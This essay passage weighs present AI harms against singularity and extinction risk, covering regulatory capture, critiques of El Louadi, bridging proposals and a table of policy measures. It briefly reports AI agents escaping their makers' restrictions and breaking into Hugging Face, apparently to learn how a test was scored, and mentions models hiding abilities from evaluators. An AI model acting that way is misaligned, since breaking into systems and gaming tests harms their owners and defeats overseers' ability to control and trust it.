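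Loi and colleagues also described how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led forums on AI policy. The fellowship gave its funders' allies access to an important office, but the forums' programme does not suggest that those allies controlled the agenda. One of the nine forums in late 2023 was about doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, high-impact uses such as health care and lending, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright. Congress passed no broad AI law on any of these subjects afterwards.

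Britain offers stronger evidence of a shift away from some present harms. Ministers created the AI Safety Institute partly because they feared losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, although it would also study fraud and child abuse.

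In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but left in place the duties on makers of the largest models. Its reasons were that technical standards were late and businesses needed relief, so the proposal is ambiguous evidence that the Commission put distant dangers ahead of present harms.

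In the United States, concern about present harms and concern about future ones lost ground together. President Trump revoked a Biden order that covered civil rights, workers and privacy as well as dangerous models. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, while keeping national security tests of the strongest models. If fear of superintelligence had crowded out rules on discrimination, those rules should have done better under an administration that mocked the fear, but they did worse. One country's experience can't settle the matter, but hostility to regulation seems to have hurt US rules on present harms more than fear of superintelligence did.

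Press coverage is even weaker evidence. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often had existential themes. Counting such stories does not show whether editors ran them instead of stories about bias or alongside them.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

One version of the complaint about self-interest concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry takes over the rules meant to restrain it and turns them to its own benefit. Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that capture by AI companies could defeat the aims of safety, fairness and transparency. People on both sides of this dispute therefore have good reason to fear it.

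In 2023, several AI executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to Sætra and Danaher, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it regulatory interference and suspected that it was meant to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. If so, it failed, because legislators kept the Act's rules on hiring and credit and added duties for the largest models, including those made by the signatories' companies.

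*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette makers met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. Loi and colleagues explain why this might suit the companies. If superintelligence never arrives or stays under control, their profits are safe, and if it escapes, profits no longer matter. But compensating people whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan would reduce profits now.

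This explains why a company might like vague warnings, but not why it would support the specific proposals. A cap on training at the level in the draft treaties would stop every leading company from building its next model, and their chief executives have not asked for that. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that regulation was essential with OpenAI's lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Around that time, OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had sponsored. The Center had organized the statement on extinction that Altman signed.

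The people who warn of extinction do not all want the same regulation. Altman signed the warning but his company opposed the bill, while the campaigners supported both. Someone who suspects the companies' motives can judge a warning by the policy the company asks for. A company that asks for voluntary standards it already meets deserves more suspicion than one that asks for audits it can't control.

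The causal argument also has gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes it as a chain in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT's success could more simply explain both the investment and the fear of AI. Companies also publicly express strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

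The best evidence on how AI companies influence regulation comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which examined news articles about large international AI events for signs of capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the study identified 27 established patterns and found methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage of summits is good evidence of who gets a platform and how companies frame the subject, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular law would have been stricter without the companies' influence. A warning can also be true whatever the motives of the people who give it.

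### "Humanity in the Age of AI", a year later

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches at a management school in Tunis, argued that the fear of superintelligence is an ideological distraction from surveillance, lost jobs and the concentration of computing power. He also argued that it misdirects public money and lets the dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety. As support, he claimed that sixty years after Good made his argument, nobody had observed any of the things it requires. Several of El Louadi's claims can be checked against events in 2026.

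El Louadi wrote that no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that people had designed every major advance. This is still mostly true. Agents have failed at open-ended research, and OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models.

El Louadi's chart of progress ended in the third quarter of 2025 and showed no acceleration. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that began in October 2025, just after his data stopped. He had written that data through 2025 could not rule out a later speed-up.

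He found that spending on AI research had grown from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so a model that already scores 90 can't gain another 16 points however fast it improves. The economists Garicano and Imas provide better evidence that progress is getting more expensive.

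El Louadi saw no strategic behaviour, only ordinary faults such as invented facts and flattery, and wrote that catastrophic failure rates had fallen by orders of magnitude each year. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent and did not try to take over, but neither invented facts nor flattery describes their coordinated attack well.

The sixty years El Louadi cites are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Good's argument concerns machines that can do research on machines, and until very recently there were none. El Louadi's division between "observable" and "speculative" risks is shaky too. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" under the current impact of observable risks, but that figure is a forecast. Most of the present harms he describes are still real, and they would be no less urgent if the risks he calls speculative also turned out to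 be real.

### Rules for the wrong danger

Even a fully attentive government acting in good faith could write rules that do nothing for the people AI is harming now. The clearest example is a rule based on computing power. A program that ranks job applicants may have needed less than a billionth of the training computation at which the EU's duties for the largest models begin. A law built only around that threshold would not cover the program, however many people it wrongly rejected. The AI Act avoids this problem by having separate rules for uses. Sætra and Danaher point out that the opposite approach, sorting AI by where people use it, also leaves some risks uncovered.

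Loi and colleagues trace the problem to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that, on this view, a violation of somebody's rights today can never count for much because future people could be so numerous. They think the two agendas will stay at odds as long as people reason this way. The criticism is sound where people do reason like this, but it does not apply to a case that considers only people now alive, or to Druzin and colleagues, who base their argument for precaution on the right to life.

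Some rules that would help with one danger would worsen another. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to disclose their training data and the designs of their models, so that outsiders can hold them to account. Anyone who fears an intelligence explosion has reason to keep those designs secret, because publishing them would help competitors go faster. One proposed treaty would even ban the publication of some research. Licences and caps might also give the existing companies a permanent lead, which would add to the concentration of power that Gebru and her co-authors oppose. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly worry about restrictions that leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

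### Attempts to join the two agendas

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that researchers who study AI's current harms and those who study its long-term risks have good reasons to read each other's work. Policies and working relationships formed over today's problems will affect how governments handle later ones. People who work on privacy and bias could use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

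The labels themselves cause some of the trouble. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- capabilities: whether the concern is existing AI or much more advanced AI
- impacts: whether the effects come soon or far in the future
- certainty: how well people understand the problem
- extremity: how large the harm might be

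An issue can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, an existing algorithm that denies loans unfairly could deepen inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" had led people to neglect such cases and experts to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, for instance, answered Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

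*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that harms from existing systems could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. Kasirzadeh developed the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk, the kind most writers discuss, is an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario for 2040, surveillance, manipulation and the loss of almost 40 per cent of existing jobs have worn down trust and institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, and governments can no longer cooperate well enough to recover.

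She argues that the two kinds of risk need different institutions. A decisive risk calls for central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI like the regime for nuclear weapons. For an accumulative risk, she recommends a network of specialized regulators that share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Governments could set up both kinds of institution.

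Kasirzadeh gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and fraud. Her scenario has many steps, though, and critics could call each one speculative, as they do the singularity. She acknowledges that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected. That makes a global collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely it is. Campaigners against discrimination don't need the scenario, since refusing someone a job because of their race is wrong whether or not it contributes to the fall of civilization.

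Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two sides should use ordinary risk management. Companies routinely plot each risk by its likelihood and impact, then choose to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while planning for changes that threaten its whole business. The method usefully makes people state their assumptions, but it does not settle how likely or harmful runaway AI is, which is what the two sides dispute. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics consider trying to measure such risks political in itself. Emily Bender, for one, has denied that people who worry about extinction are natural allies of those working on present harms.

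In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two sides cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying disagreement won't end soon. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, for example, did not agree on why people have rights. Stix and Maas thought similar agreements were possible on military AI, disinformation, the publication of risky research, and tools for monitoring or manipulating citizens. They also warned that public quarrels can make a community lose influence, as they believe happened to nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s.

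They also identified weaknesses in their own proposal. Such an agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it ends. It may also prevent a debate that would have led to a better policy. They thought the worst outcome would be agreement on principles too vague to act on. The appeal that 22 leaders published in September 2026 has some of this weakness, since the leaders promised only to explore an institution.

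### Which measures serve which purpose

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use in the singularity scenario | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which products hurt people, and how often | Governments get early signs that AI systems are evading control | Both |
| Testing before release | Testers can find bias, unsafe advice and help with fraud | Testers can find dangerous abilities, but only in models that a company plans to release | Both, but mainly present harms |
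| Outside evaluation | Auditors can check what companies claim about their products | Evaluators inside a laboratory can see how far AI has taken over the research | Both |
| Liability | Victims get compensation, and companies have a reason to take care | Fear of lawsuits may discourage risky work, but no court can undo an irreversible loss | Mainly present harms |
| Anti-discrimination rules | People can challenge unfair decisions about jobs, loans and benefits | Almost none | Present harms |
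| Limits on automated AI research | Little direct use | Governments can slow the feedback loop itself | Singularity scenario |
| Caps on computing power | Data centres might use less electricity and water | Developers take longer to build more capable models | Singularity scenario |

Three of the seven measures would help with both dangers and are among the least drastic, which makes them good candidates for the kind of agreement Stix and Maas describe. But whether a measure helps with both depends on how officials write it. If a law defines an incident as physical injury or damage above a certain sum, regulators will hear about neither a biased hiring tool nor an agent that escaped from a test and did no damage. Evaluators who can tell whether a model hides its abilities may know nothing about employment law. An agency that can afford ten inspectors still has to decide which kind to hire,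 so some competition for resources will remain even after an agreement in principle.

### Long-term risks that arrived in 2026

Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions help to classify the events of 2026. In 2020 most researchers would have called AI escaping its makers' restrictions a long-term risk, but OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. Their capabilities were current, their impact was immediate, and investigators could document it. The impact was not extreme, since people stopped the agents and Hugging Face, whose systems they had entered, survived. For Hugging Face, the break-in was a present harm of a familiar kind.

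The same has happened, to a lesser degree, with AI that improves AI. It was theoretical when the White House committee considered it in 2016, but Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. A government can want this information without holding a theory of superintelligence.

These cases weaken the complaint that loss of control is science fiction, and they make it harder to treat the subject as unrelated to ordinary computer crime. An agent that breaks into a website to learn how a test is scored is evidence of how AI systems behave, but the claim that such behavior could lead to a takeover still rests on argument, not documented harm. People who worked on present harms before 2026 can also point out that the incidents had a familiar cause, a company that ran powerful software with poor safeguards.

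Much of the remaining dispute is about whether the speed of AI development is itself a danger. Someone who cares only about present harms can readily support incident reports and outside evaluators, but has little reason to limit automated research or cap computing power, and may fear that such measures would entrench the largest companies. Evidence about how fast AI improves does not settle the other dispute, which is about who decides. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors asked for the people AI already affects to have a say, including gig workers, migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and moderators traumatized by filtering what AI systems produce.
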